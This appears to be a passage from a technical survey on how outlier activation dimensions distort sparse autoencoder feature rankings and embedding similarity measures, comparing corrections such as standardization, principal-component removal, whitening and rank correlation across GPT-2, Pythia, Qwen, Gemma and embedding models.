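The two Gemma-2 models, with PC1 shares of 78% and 69%, do not show the reversal under TopK. Their most important features recurred at rates of 87% and 92%, well above the dictionary average. However, their content FVU is still three to five times their total FVU, so total FVU can be misleading even for these models.

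The problem also varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds about 93% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, where the top 50 recurred at rates of 14% and 8%. At the last layer, PC1 holds 11% of the variance and the top 50 recurred at a rate of 96%. Training an SAE only on the last layer would therefore not reveal the problem.

Llama-3.1-8B lies in between. About 62 of its features cover PC1 and are active almost only at the first position, and 3% of them recur. Delisle and Tan attribute Llama's milder reversal to this concentration, but that can't be the whole reason, because GPT-2's outlier is just as concentrated at the first position and its reversal is among the strongest. The models also differ in their first token, which is always the same start-of-text marker in Llama but an ordinary word in GPT-2. Running Llama without the marker did not remove the direction, which still held 91%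 of the variance after the first position was dropped. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the marker cut PC1's share from 77% to 9%.

For GPT-2, a simple remedy is to ignore the loss at the first position. When Delisle and Tan did this while ranking the features of the same dictionaries, the sharing rate of the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70%.

The result also depends on the ablation method. Setting an active feature to zero gives it a value it may never have on that token. When each positive activation was instead replaced with another positive value of the same feature, the top 50 recurred at 83% in GPT-2 and 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, but at 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Much of the reversal therefore depends on zeroing in some models but not in others.

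### Relation to other work on seed dependence

Tiling is a separate problem from the general instability of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42%, and about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of eight others. SAEs shared fewer features when they had larger dictionaries or more active features, and shared more when they were trained longer or with an L1 penalty.

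Most of these SAEs take as input the output of one feed-forward block, not the residual stream. The Pythia-160M experiment used the sixth of 12 blocks, and middle blocks usually add little to the outlier coordinates, so PC1 tiling is probably not the main cause of the instability there. Delisle and Tan's results support this, since training without PC1 repaired the top of the ranking but left the sharing rate of whole dictionaries between 44% and 68%.

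Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and estimated how often each feature of one run reappears in the others. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. Masking random samples of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones. Stable features thus carried most of the useful signal, which seems at first to contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features in their GPT-2 dictionaries were the unstable ones.

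The sampling explains part of this. A dictionary has only dozens of tiles, and their number did not grow when Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary's width. If Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries had 65 tiles, tiles would make up about 4% of the roughly 1,600 unstable features, so a random sample would contain few of them.

Their data probably contained less outlier variance as well. With 64 active features, their dictionaries explained 89% of GPT-2's variance, against 99.6% for the smaller dictionaries of Delisle and Tan. A larger dictionary should explain more, and given the split along PC1, such a low score is very unlikely if one easily reconstructed direction holds 97% of the variance. Longer passages or a different normalization could have reduced the outlier variance. The unstable features in their study also look different, since automatic descriptions tied them mostly to letter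 patterns and word fragments, such as words that start with "Tor".

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. The unstable features from one run span nearly the same subspace as those from another, even though the individual features don't match. They reproduced this with synthetic data that combined 80 unrestricted directions with 20 confined to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. PC1 tiling is a related ambiguity, but its tiles point mostly away from PC1 and cancel one another, whereas features in the plane mix directions within it.

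The spaces that PC1-aligned features span are also partly reproducible between runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Delisle and Tan measured an overlap of 0.36 for Qwen, compared with 0.04 expected by chance. For GPT-2, the overlap was 0.68, closer to the 0.59 expected by chance.

Aligned features appear in published dictionaries too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which Delisle and Tan cite, found pairs of features pointing in opposite directions along PC1 in Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. These features are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens. Pairs make sense because feature activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs one feature for tokens above the mean along PC1 and another for those below it. This may be why the Gemma-2-2B dictionary in Delisle and Tan's study has two strongly aligned features.

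## Correcting embeddings before measuring similarity

A researcher can keep cosine similarity or CKA and transform the vectors before comparing them. Most corrections take a few lines of code. They differ in what they must estimate from data and in whether they still work when the outlier is spread over several coordinates. In the formulas below, x is the embedding (the vector for a word, token or sentence), and μ is the average embedding over a reference corpus.

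### Subtracting the mean

x′ = x − μ

Centering requires only the mean of each coordinate. In the earlier toy example, it brings the average cosine similarity of random pairs to zero, but the outlier still determines which pairs look similar because centering does not change its variance. In the dot product of two centered tokens, the outlier's term has a standard deviation of 30 · 30 = 900, while the other 767 terms together have a standard deviation of about 28. Centering alone therefore works only when the outlier is nearly constant.

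Centering brings the average similarity close to zero whatever the variances of the dimensions are, so a low average afterward is weak evidence that the scores have become informative. Centering doesn't change linear CKA or Euclidean RSA scores, which already ignore shared offsets.

### Standardization

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ gives all 768 coordinates equal variance, so the toy outlier contributes 1/768 of the total variance. The correction requires 1,536 estimates, a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate.

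Standardization fails on the rotated toy example from the first section because it uses only the variances on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The rotation moves most of the outlier's variance into the off-diagonal entries, which are the covariances between coordinates. This is usually a minor risk in transformers, since most known outliers lie on one or two coordinates.

Rare extreme values are a bigger problem. In the toy version with a massive activation, the coordinate equals 2,000 at one token in a thousand and has a standard deviation of about 63. Standardization reduces the extreme value to 31.6, which still contributes more than half of that token's squared length. Two tokens with the extreme value therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.57 even if they share nothing else. At ordinary tokens, dividing by 63 nearly removes the coordinate.

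### Zeroing chosen coordinates

x′ᵢ = 0 for each coordinate i on a list of outliers

Luo and colleagues call zeroing an outlier coordinate "clipping", a word that usually means capping values at a limit. For cosine similarity, zeroing a coordinate is the same as deleting it. In the toy example, this removes the outlier completely, along with whatever that coordinate represents. In the rotated version, zeroing one coordinate removes only 1/768 of the outlier.

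The researcher has to know which coordinates to zero, and these differ between models and even between training runs. When Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch, its dominant coordinate was 81 instead of 588. The coordinates also differ between layers. *Rogue Dimensions in Multilingual Embeddings* (Fastowski, 2022) reports that dimension 588 of XLM-R is an outlier in every layer but shrinks sharply in layer 12, while dimension 741 emerges only at layer 9 and peaks in the last layer.

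Fastowski also tested shrinking the outlier dimension instead of zeroing it, in case it held useful information at the wrong scale. The test used Tatoeba, a task in which a model finds a sentence's English translation among up to 1,000 candidates by cosine similarity. XLM-R's accuracy was 50.35% with the original vectors, 52.99% with dimension 588 set to zero, and 53.02% with that dimension divided by 15, roughly its average magnitude. On this task, then, it made almost no difference whether the dimension was removed or kept at an ordinary scale.

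### Removing the top principal components

x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ [uᵢ · (x − μ)] uᵢ

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) proposed correcting word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe by subtracting their mean, then removing their projections onto the D directions of greatest variance, u₁ to u_D. The mean vector's length was one sixth to one half of the vectors' average length, and about ten of the 300 principal components held a disproportionate share of the variance. The two largest components were closely related to word frequency. The paper recommends setting D to about d/100, where d is the number of coordinates, which gives 3 for 300 coordinates and 7 for 768.

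In the toy example, D = 1 removes the outlier whatever its direction. D = 7 would also delete six ordinary directions, which together hold less than 1% of the ordinary variance. In a real model whose variance falls off gradually, the deleted directions would hold more, and they may carry meaning. Mu and Viswanath's algorithm, as printed, projects the uncentered vector onto the components. Followed literally, it would leave the outlier in the toy example at a constant −100.

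Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, study a variant that needs only the mean. With μ̂ as the mean scaled to length 1, it removes each vector's component along that direction:

x′ = x − (x · μ̂) μ̂

In the toy example, the mean lies along the outlier's axis, so projecting out the mean's direction removes the outlier and its variance, whereas subtracting the mean leaves the variance in place. The projection would not remove a high-variance outlier whose mean is zero. Ren and colleagues also argue that projection tolerates estimation error better. Subtracting a slightly wrong mean leaves the whole error in every vector, while projection cancels the part of the error parallel to the mean.

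### Whitening

x̃ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

The columns of U are the principal components and Λ holds their variances. The transformation rotates the data onto its principal components and scales each to variance 1. In the toy example, this gives the same result as standardization because the coordinates are uncorrelated. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied it to sentence vectors from BERT in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*.

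Unlike standardization, whitening gives the same similarities whether or not the embeddings are rotated. The dot product of u and v after whitening is (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. If a matrix R rotates all the vectors, Σ becomes RΣRᵀ, and the rotations cancel in the product.

Whitening requires far more data than the other corrections because Σ has 295,296 separate entries for 768 coordinates. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. Random matrix theory predicts that a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 vectors has component variances between about 0.015 and 3.5. Whitening new vectors with these estimates would stretch some directions 15 times as much as others, even though the true variances are equal. With 100,000 vectors, the estimates range from 0.83 to 1.18.

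Whitening can destroy all the information in the embeddings. If a researcher fits it on 768-dimensional embeddings of 769 or fewer sentences and applies it to the same sentences, every pair receives the same cosine similarity. Even with plenty of data, whitening gives mostly noisy directions the same weight as meaningful ones. Su and colleagues therefore also tested keeping only the 256 largest components of BERT-base embeddings.

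### Ranks

x′ᵢ = rank of xᵢ among the d values of x

Spearman's ρ ranks the coordinates within each vector and correlates the ranks, which requires no reference corpus. In the toy example, the outlier always ranks highest and adds a constant 0.004 to every score, while random variation is typically 0.036. But if a rotation spreads the outlier across all coordinates, positively in half and negatively in the other half, the positive half outranks the negative half in nearly every vector. Two random tokens then have a rank correlation of about 0.75.

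Ranking also does not remove smaller offsets. A coordinate that averages 2 while the others average 0 ranks near the top of most vectors, which makes the vectors look slightly more alike.

| Correction | Estimates for 768 coordinates | Toy example | Toy example, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | 768 averages | Outlier still dominates | Outlier still dominates |
| Standardization | 768 averages, 768 standard deviations | Works | Outlier still dominates |
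| Zeroing coordinates | A list of outliers | Works | Almost no effect |
| Removing top components | 768 averages, D directions | Works | Works |
| Whitening | 768 averages, 295,296 covariance entries | Works | Works |
| Ranks | None | Works | Random pairs score about 0.75 |

### What whitening does to CKA

Linear CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances, λᵢμⱼ. If a researcher whitens both representations, all these variances equal 1 and the formula becomes

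CKA = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(pq)

Here p and q are the numbers of directions in the two representations, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between direction i of one and direction j of the other. The singular values of the matrix of rᵢⱼ are the canonical correlations, so the numerator is the sum of their squares. When p = q, whitened linear CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

In the worked cases from the section on CKA, whitening moves the scores close to what a researcher would want. It lowers the score from 0.99 to about 0.01 when the representations share only the outlier, and raises it from 0.10 to 0.995 when they share everything except the outlier.

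Whitened CKA also depends on sample size, as canonical correlation does. For unrelated data with N inputs, each squared correlation averages 1/(N − 1), so the score averages √(pq)/(N − 1). With p = q = 768 directions, the average score is 0.77 for 1,000 inputs and 0.08 for 10,000. With 769 inputs or fewer, the score is exactly 1 for any two representations. Debiased CKA cannot fix this, because whitening has already made the two tables of dot products identical.

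Whitening only one representation keeps the other's variance weights, so an outlier in the other one still has too much influence. Standardizing both gives the same scores as whitening in the worked cases if the outlier lies on a single coordinate. Unlike whitening, it preserves the correlations among ordinary coordinates, so a direction that many coordinates share still counts for more than one that appears in a single coordinate. This keeps some of the variance weighting that made CKA useful for matching layers.

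### Word-similarity evidence

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of the corrections on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They used four datasets in which people had rated the similarity or relatedness of two words (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500), with 4,577 pairs in total. To represent a word, they averaged its hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between each model's similarity scores and the human ratings.

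Standardization was the most consistent correction, improving results at every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions had such high variance that they still determined the scores after centering, as in the toy example.

Removing seven principal components usually helped, but in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 the correlation with human ratings remained about as poor as before. In RoBERTa, removing only the first component worked better, which suggests that some of the other six carried word meaning. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components didn't help significantly, no matter how many were removed. The toy example cannot explain that failure, because removing the first component completely corrects the distortion in that example. Standardization rescales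 every coordinate, so it may have corrected smaller imbalances that removing the largest components left in place.

Using ranks improved the correlation in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or component removal did. Spearman's ρ is therefore a reasonable choice when no reference corpus is available.

These tests averaged each word's embeddings over hundreds of contexts, which cancels much of the variation between single occurrences of the word. For example, an outlier dimension that depends on a token's position averages to nearly the same value for every word. The results are therefore weaker evidence about single-token hidden states, which keep this variation.

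Static word vectors benefit less, as expected given that they lack dominant dimensions. Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and two or three components, which raised scores on seven word-similarity datasets by an average of 1.7 points, where 100 is a perfect rank correlation. GloVe's scores rose most on the harder datasets, for example from 40.8 to 45.0 on SimLex-999, but fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on RG65, which has only 65 pairs.

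### Sentence-similarity evidence

Most sentence-level tests use semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets, which contain sentence pairs with human ratings from 0 to 5. The studies below compute the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors, and report it multiplied by 100. They use the same seven datasets, including SICK-Relatedness (SICK).

*WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested whitening on four models, including LaBSE, which had already been trained to place a sentence and its translations close together. Su and colleagues tested BERT and Sentence-BERT (SBERT), computing the whitening statistics either from each test dataset's sentences, without the ratings, or from a separate collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI). Where a study does not report an average over the seven datasets, the average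 given here is calculated from its published scores.

| Model | Correction | Average before | Average after | SICK before | SICK after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Zeroing outliers | 57.5 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.7 | Luo and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | Zeroing outliers | 56.9 | 59.1 | 64.7 | 64.8 | Luo and colleagues |
| BERT-base | Whitening, NLI statistics | 63.7 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 63.6 | Su and colleagues |
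| BERT-base | Whitening, test-set statistics | 63.7 | 69.2 | 63.8 | 60.6 | Su and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | Whitening | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 | Huang and colleagues |
| DistilBERT | Whitening | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 | Huang and colleagues |
| LaBSE | Whitening | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 | Huang and colleagues |
| SBERT-base | Whitening, NLI statistics | 75.0 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 76.3 | Su and colleagues |
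| SBERT-base | Whitening, test-set statistics | 75.0 | 76.6 | 74.8 | 72.5 | Su and colleagues |

Whitening improved models without similarity training by four to eight points and helped LaBSE and SBERT much less. Zeroing outliers added two to three points, but its rows are not directly comparable with the others because Luo and colleagues reported the best layer for each dataset, while the other studies averaged the first and last layers. The choice of layers matters as much as the correction. In Huang and colleagues' results, BERT scored 56.0 with the last layer alone and 63.0 with the first and last combined, before any whitening.

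Outliers only partly explain why BERT's sentence vectors do poorly. Even after Luo and colleagues zeroed the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa, averaged GloVe vectors beat both models on the STS datasets from 2012 to 2015.

SICK is an exception to the gains from whitening. Scores fell for all four models that Huang and colleagues tested. In Su and colleagues' tests, BERT's score fell by about three points with statistics from SICK itself but hardly changed with NLI statistics. Whitening shrinks the directions along which the reference sentences differ most. If the reference corpus is the test set, those may be the differences that people judged. Keeping only 256 components recovered part of the loss, raising BERT's score from 60.6 to 62.2, so amplified noise probably contributed too.

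### Multilingual models

Hämmerl and colleagues compared several corrections on Tatoeba and on four cross-lingual semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets. Along with whitening, they tested cluster-based isotropy enhancement, which groups the vectors into clusters, centers each cluster and removes its 12 largest principal components. Each STS figure below is the average of the published Pearson correlations for the four datasets.

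| Model | Tatoeba, original | Tatoeba, whitened | STS, original | STS, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 50.4% | 70.0% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| mBERT | 37.5% | 45.1% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 85.2% | 87.4% | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Zeroing 18 large dimensions of XLM-R raised its accuracy on Tatoeba to 60.1%, achieving about half the gain from whitening. The researchers chose these dimensions using the Tatoeba data, which would be impractical in a deployed system. Cluster-based removal did about as well as whitening, reaching 69.0% for XLM-R and 45.8% for mBERT. The smaller gain for mBERT fits the earlier finding that it is less anisotropic than XLM-R.

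Even after correction, the embeddings perform worse than S-BERT's. In XLM-R, English sentences and their Arabic or Bengali translations formed almost separate clouds, and the Bengali and English clouds had very different shapes. A single linear transformation of the whole space cannot fully align them. Whitening S-BERT's own embeddings lowered the correlation on all four STS datasets, and Hämmerl and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same when removing dominant directions from a model with S-BERT training.

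A correction can also affect languages differently, and an average over 36 languages hides these differences. When Fastowski zeroed dimension 588 in XLM-R, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 41.0% for Kazakh but fell from 50.5% to 48.5% for Hindi. In a version of XLM-R trained further to align its languages, the same change raised accuracy for Malayalam from 25.5% to 63.2%.

### Current embedding models

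All the similarity results above come from models released by 2022, most of them by 2020. Developers now usually train embedding models contrastively, pulling the vectors of matching texts together and pushing those of other texts apart. This training could already have removed much of the distortion that the corrections target, as it appears to have done in S-BERT.

The largest recent test suggests that contrastive training does not always remove a large mean vector from embeddings. Ren and colleagues examined 38 embedding models from 15 organizations. Because nearly all the models produce vectors of length 1, the squared length of the mean vector equals the average cosine similarity of random texts. In the five models they studied most closely, the mean vector's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85, which implies average similarities of 0.04 to 0.72.

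They tested nine variants, including controls, on those five models using several hundred tasks from the MMTEB benchmark. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Model | Length of mean | Subtracting the mean | Removing the mean direction | Removing PC1 | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
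| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Removing one direction helped slightly in the models with a large mean, while whitening lowered every model's score. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, because the whitening statistics came from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. In these models, a direction's variance seems to indicate how important it is, and whitening discards that information.

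The mean direction and PC1 are the same in the toy example, but they were nearly at right angles in three of the five models (cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.07). A large offset and a large variance can therefore be separate problems in current embedding models. Removing either direction still gave almost the same benefit. Removing a random direction had no effect, so the gains do not come simply from having one dimension fewer.

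The scores in the table don't measure only similarity. When Ren and colleagues subtracted the mean without rescaling the vectors to length 1, e5-large-instruct gained only 0.07 points instead of 0.59. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the two versions must give identical results on any task that uses it. The difference must come from other tasks, such as those that train a classifier on the vectors.

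Removing the mean direction clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened it in none. Results for retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents, were mixed, and one family of five models produced about four fifths of the total gain. Ren and colleagues added models with large means after noticing that these benefited most, so the proportion of embedding models that would improve is probably smaller.

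The variants did not include standardization or ranks, which improved nearly every layer in the older word-similarity tests. But the 2026 comparison of cosine and rank metrics described earlier suggests that ranks still help in embedding models whose vectors crowd together.

Other studies also found that whitening is a poor default outside similarity tasks. *Just Rank* (2022) found that whitening and component removal greatly improved similarity scores but left performance on downstream tasks unchanged or made it worse. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening reduced classification accuracy for all eight models on all seven datasets, by up to 11 points for LLaMA models, although it improved STS scores for some models. Because an invertible linear map doesn't change which classes a linear classifier can separate, the losses probably come from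 the classifier's regularization or training, which treat the noise directions that whitening amplifies like any others. A later section covers whether the model itself relies on the directions that these corrections shrink.

Whitening can still help when the search method needs uncorrelated coordinates. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) organizes document vectors into a tree and reports that whitening improved its retrieval scores for three embedding models on two datasets.

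### Choosing the reference corpus and tokens

The statistics can come from the data under study or from a separate corpus. Using the data under study fits the correction closely, but the similarity of two sentences then depends on which other sentences are in the set. This approach is also unsuitable for small sets. Each cross-lingual STS dataset that Hämmerl and colleagues used has 250 pairs, or 500 sentences, and their models have 768 coordinates, so exact whitening on a whole dataset would give every pair the same score. They presumably used regularization, pooled more sentences or treated the two languages separately.

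Directions estimated from a single dataset can also reflect its subject matter. Mu and Viswanath raise this problem with an earlier method that removed the top direction of each test set. In a set of headlines, for example, that direction may represent what news articles have in common. Mu and Viswanath instead estimated their directions from the entire vocabulary.

If the statistics used for the correction come from a separate corpus, that corpus must resemble the data closely enough. Suppose the outlier dimension in the toy example has a mean of 100 in the reference corpus but 130 in the new texts, perhaps because they contain more punctuation. Subtracting the old mean leaves an offset of 30, which gives random tokens an average cosine similarity of about 0.28. After standardization, the same shift is only one standard deviation, and the average similarity is about 0.001.

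Whitening is the correction most vulnerable to a change of domain, because it multiplies low-variance directions by large factors. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the reference corpus and 0.3 in the new texts, whitening raises the latter to 30. This creates an outlier with 54% of the variance, as large as the one in the toy example. Standardization has the same weakness only for coordinates that barely vary in the reference corpus. The mean vector may transfer better. Ren and colleagues found that their models' mean vectors were nearly the same across languages and prompts, but that finding does not show whether the covariances transfer.

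If a model has massive activations only at the first token, including that token in the statistics inflates the standard deviation. Standardizing then nearly erases the affected coordinate for all other tokens, as in the example with the value of 2,000. Excluding first tokens from both the statistics and the comparison avoids this, but it doesn't help in models such as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, whose extreme values appear at every token.

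When a sentence vector is the average of its token vectors, an extreme value at the first token also makes similarity depend on sentence length. A value of 2,000 there adds 200 to the average over a sentence of 10 tokens but only 50 over one of 40. Huang and colleagues kept BERT's special first token in the average, while Hämmerl and colleagues left out all special tokens. Leaving out special tokens is not enough for a model like GPT-2, which can have extreme values at the first position even when the token there is an ordinary word.

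## Normalization choices before dictionary learning

Training an SAE is a form of dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that combining a few of them can rebuild each activation. Some of the corrections that help cosine similarity also apply here, but the researcher must be able to undo them because the SAE's output usually has to go back into the language model.

Suppose the researcher multiplies each activation by a matrix T before training. The SAE then minimizes the squared error of Tx, which in terms of the original activations is

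(x − x̂)ᵀ M (x − x̂), where M = TᵀT

The matrix M determines how much an error in each direction counts. Without preprocessing, M is the identity, so squared error counts equally in every direction. The table shows the weighting under six options, ordered roughly by how much they change the data.

| Option | Needed to undo it | Weight of a squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One scale factor for the dataset | One number | Same for all tokens and directions |
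| Unit norm per token | One number per token | Divided by the token's squared length |
| Subtracting the vector's own mean, then unit norm | Two numbers per token | As above, but zero for errors in the average of the coordinates |
| Leaving out tokens | The rule for which tokens to skip | Zero for skipped tokens |
| PCA whitening | The mean and a d × d matrix | Divided by the variance of its direction |
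| PC1 bypass | The mean, the PC1 direction and one number per token | Zero along PC1, unchanged elsewhere |

Delisle and Tan compared five of these options against plain centering, using TopK SAEs, three seeds and 64 held-out sequences. They undid each transformation before measuring the error. The table gives the content FVU. The bypass SAEs use 63 features plus the PC1 coefficient, and the others use 64 features.

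| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 13.7% | 22.1% | 32.3% | 19.8% |
| Unit norm | 13.8% | 22.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Own mean and unit norm | 13.8% | 22.2% | 47.4% | 19.5% |
| Training without high-norm tokens | 7,687% | 185% | 25,329% | 2,427% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| PC1 bypass | 13.4% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 19.5% |

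The choice between reasonable methods makes a large difference only in Qwen. The values above 100% mean that the error exceeded the variance to be explained.

### One scale factor for the whole dataset

The mildest option divides every activation at a given location in the model by the same number. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used it for more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, scaling the activations at each location to an average squared length of 1. Raw lengths can vary by orders of magnitude between locations, so without scaling, a sparsity penalty tuned for one location would not suit another. After training, they built the factor into each SAE's weights, so users can pass in raw activations.

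Scaling multiplies all activations by the same constant, so PC1 keeps its share of the variance and total FVU understates the content error as much as before. Scaling only changes the balance between the reconstruction error and the penalty, and an outlier can distort that balance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds nearly all the variance, a content feature that explains 1% of the content variance lowers the scaled reconstruction loss by about 0.00001, compared with 0.01 in a layer without a dominant direction. For content features in Qwen, the same penalty coefficient is therefore nearly 900 times as strong relative to the reduction in reconstruction loss.

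The kind of average used for scaling also matters. Lieberum and colleagues note that other researchers scale to a mean length of √d instead. In the toy example with a value of 2,000 at one token in a thousand, ordinary tokens have a length of about 28. The mean length is 30, but the root-mean-square length is 69. Scaling by the root-mean-square length would make ordinary tokens about 2.5 times shorter than they would be without the spike, while scaling by the mean length would shorten them only slightly.

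### Unit norm and the vector's own mean

Dividing each centered activation by its own length leaves only its direction. An activation 30 times as long as its neighbours then counts no more in the loss than they do. On raw activations, the same relative error would add 900 times as much to the squared-error loss. The length differs for every token, so the researcher cannot build it into the weights and has to store it alongside the active features to recover the original scale.

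Scaling each token's activation vector to unit norm works much better against outliers at a few tokens than against outliers at every token. In the toy example with a massive activation, it cuts the coordinate's share of the variance from 84% to about 0.2%, because the extreme token ends up the same length as every other. In the version with a standard deviation of 30 at every token, the share only falls from 54% to about 37%.

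OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 also subtract the mean of each vector's d coordinates from that vector before dividing it by its length. The subtraction removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. An outlier on a single coordinate has almost no component along that direction. For a toy token whose outlier is 100, the subtraction removes 13 of the token's squared length of 10,767, or 0.12%. It therefore does little about basis-aligned outliers, and almost all the benefit comes from the division.

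In Qwen, this combination raised content error from 32% to 47% and the model's loss from 2.50 to 2.66 nats, likely because the loss on unit vectors gives little weight to content at extreme tokens. PC1 makes up nearly all of such a token's length, so content is a tiny part of the unit vector. Restoring the original length then magnifies the remaining error.

### Leaving out first tokens or high-norm tokens

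Another option is to leave the activations as they are and drop the troublesome tokens from the training data. Lieberum and colleagues skipped the start-of-text marker, the end-of-text marker and padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the Qwen team, which trained SAEs for its own models, instead removed activations with extremely large norms. These occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The report does not state a cutoff.

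Skipping the first position helps more in some models than in others. It nearly removes PC1's dominance in GPT-2, but lowers PC1's share of the variance only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M. Dropping tokens by position can also give different results from dropping them by type. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position of the array lowered PC1's share from 77% to 67%, while dropping special tokens lowered it to 15%. Padding at the start of shorter texts would explain the difference, because it moves the start marker to a later position.

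An SAE trained without high-norm tokens can perform poorly when it is later applied to them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without any token whose centered length exceeded ten times the median, then tested them on all tokens. GPT-2's loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 with the standard SAE, and Gemma-2-2B's was 3.77, compared with 3.04. In GPT-2 the total FVU reached 353%, so predicting the average activation for every token would have been more accurate.

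On the remaining tokens, filtering and bypass had content errors within 0.1 percentage points of each other in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen, filtering had a content error of 34%, compared with 28% for the standard SAE, which uses no preprocessing, and 24% for bypass. Qwen's outlier persists below the cutoff, where the standard SAE's content error was about 20 times its total error.

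Filtering is thus reasonable for models whose extreme values occur at a few known tokens, as long as the researcher applies the same filter when using the SAE. When inserting the SAE into the model, this means leaving the hidden states of the filtered tokens unchanged.

### PCA whitening

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) point out in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that whitening is a standard first step in older work on sparse coding, but that SAE researchers have largely ignored it.

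They support whitening with a two-dimensional simulation. They mixed two sparse signals, tried every pair of candidate directions on a fine grid, and recorded how sparse the resulting code was and how well the directions matched the true ones. On the raw mixture, the sparsest solutions were often incorrect. After whitening, the sparsest solutions were the correct ones. They say the effect on real activations with thousands of dimensions still needs quantitative analysis.

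The main experiment used SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 features and 500 million training tokens each. The ReLU SAEs used three penalty strengths, and the TopK SAEs allowed 80 or 160 active features. The paper reports 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but these settings give only 20 combinations, so the 40 probably already include the whitened and unwhitened versions.

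They scored the SAEs with SAEBench, a public benchmark:

- The loss score measures how well the model's next-token predictions survive when the SAE's output replaces the hidden state.
- Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can solve 35 yes-or-no tasks using a single feature.
- Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions.
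- Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features of one class harms only that class.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
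| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Sarawatula and Klindt report the effects of whitening as relative changes. For ReLU SAEs, sparse probing rose by 7.15% (5.4 percentage points) and explained variance fell by 5.02%. Targeted probe perturbation rose by 372%, but from a value close to zero. For TopK SAEs, only the gain in sparse probing was statistically significant among the three interpretability measures. On the other two, whitening narrowed the gap between the designs, but the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the unwhitened TopK SAEs.

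Part of the ReLU gain could also come from a difference in sparsity. The comparison used the same L1 coefficient with and without whitening, but whitening changes the scale of the activations, so the same coefficient can produce a different number of active features. The TopK results are more reliable because TopK fixes that number.

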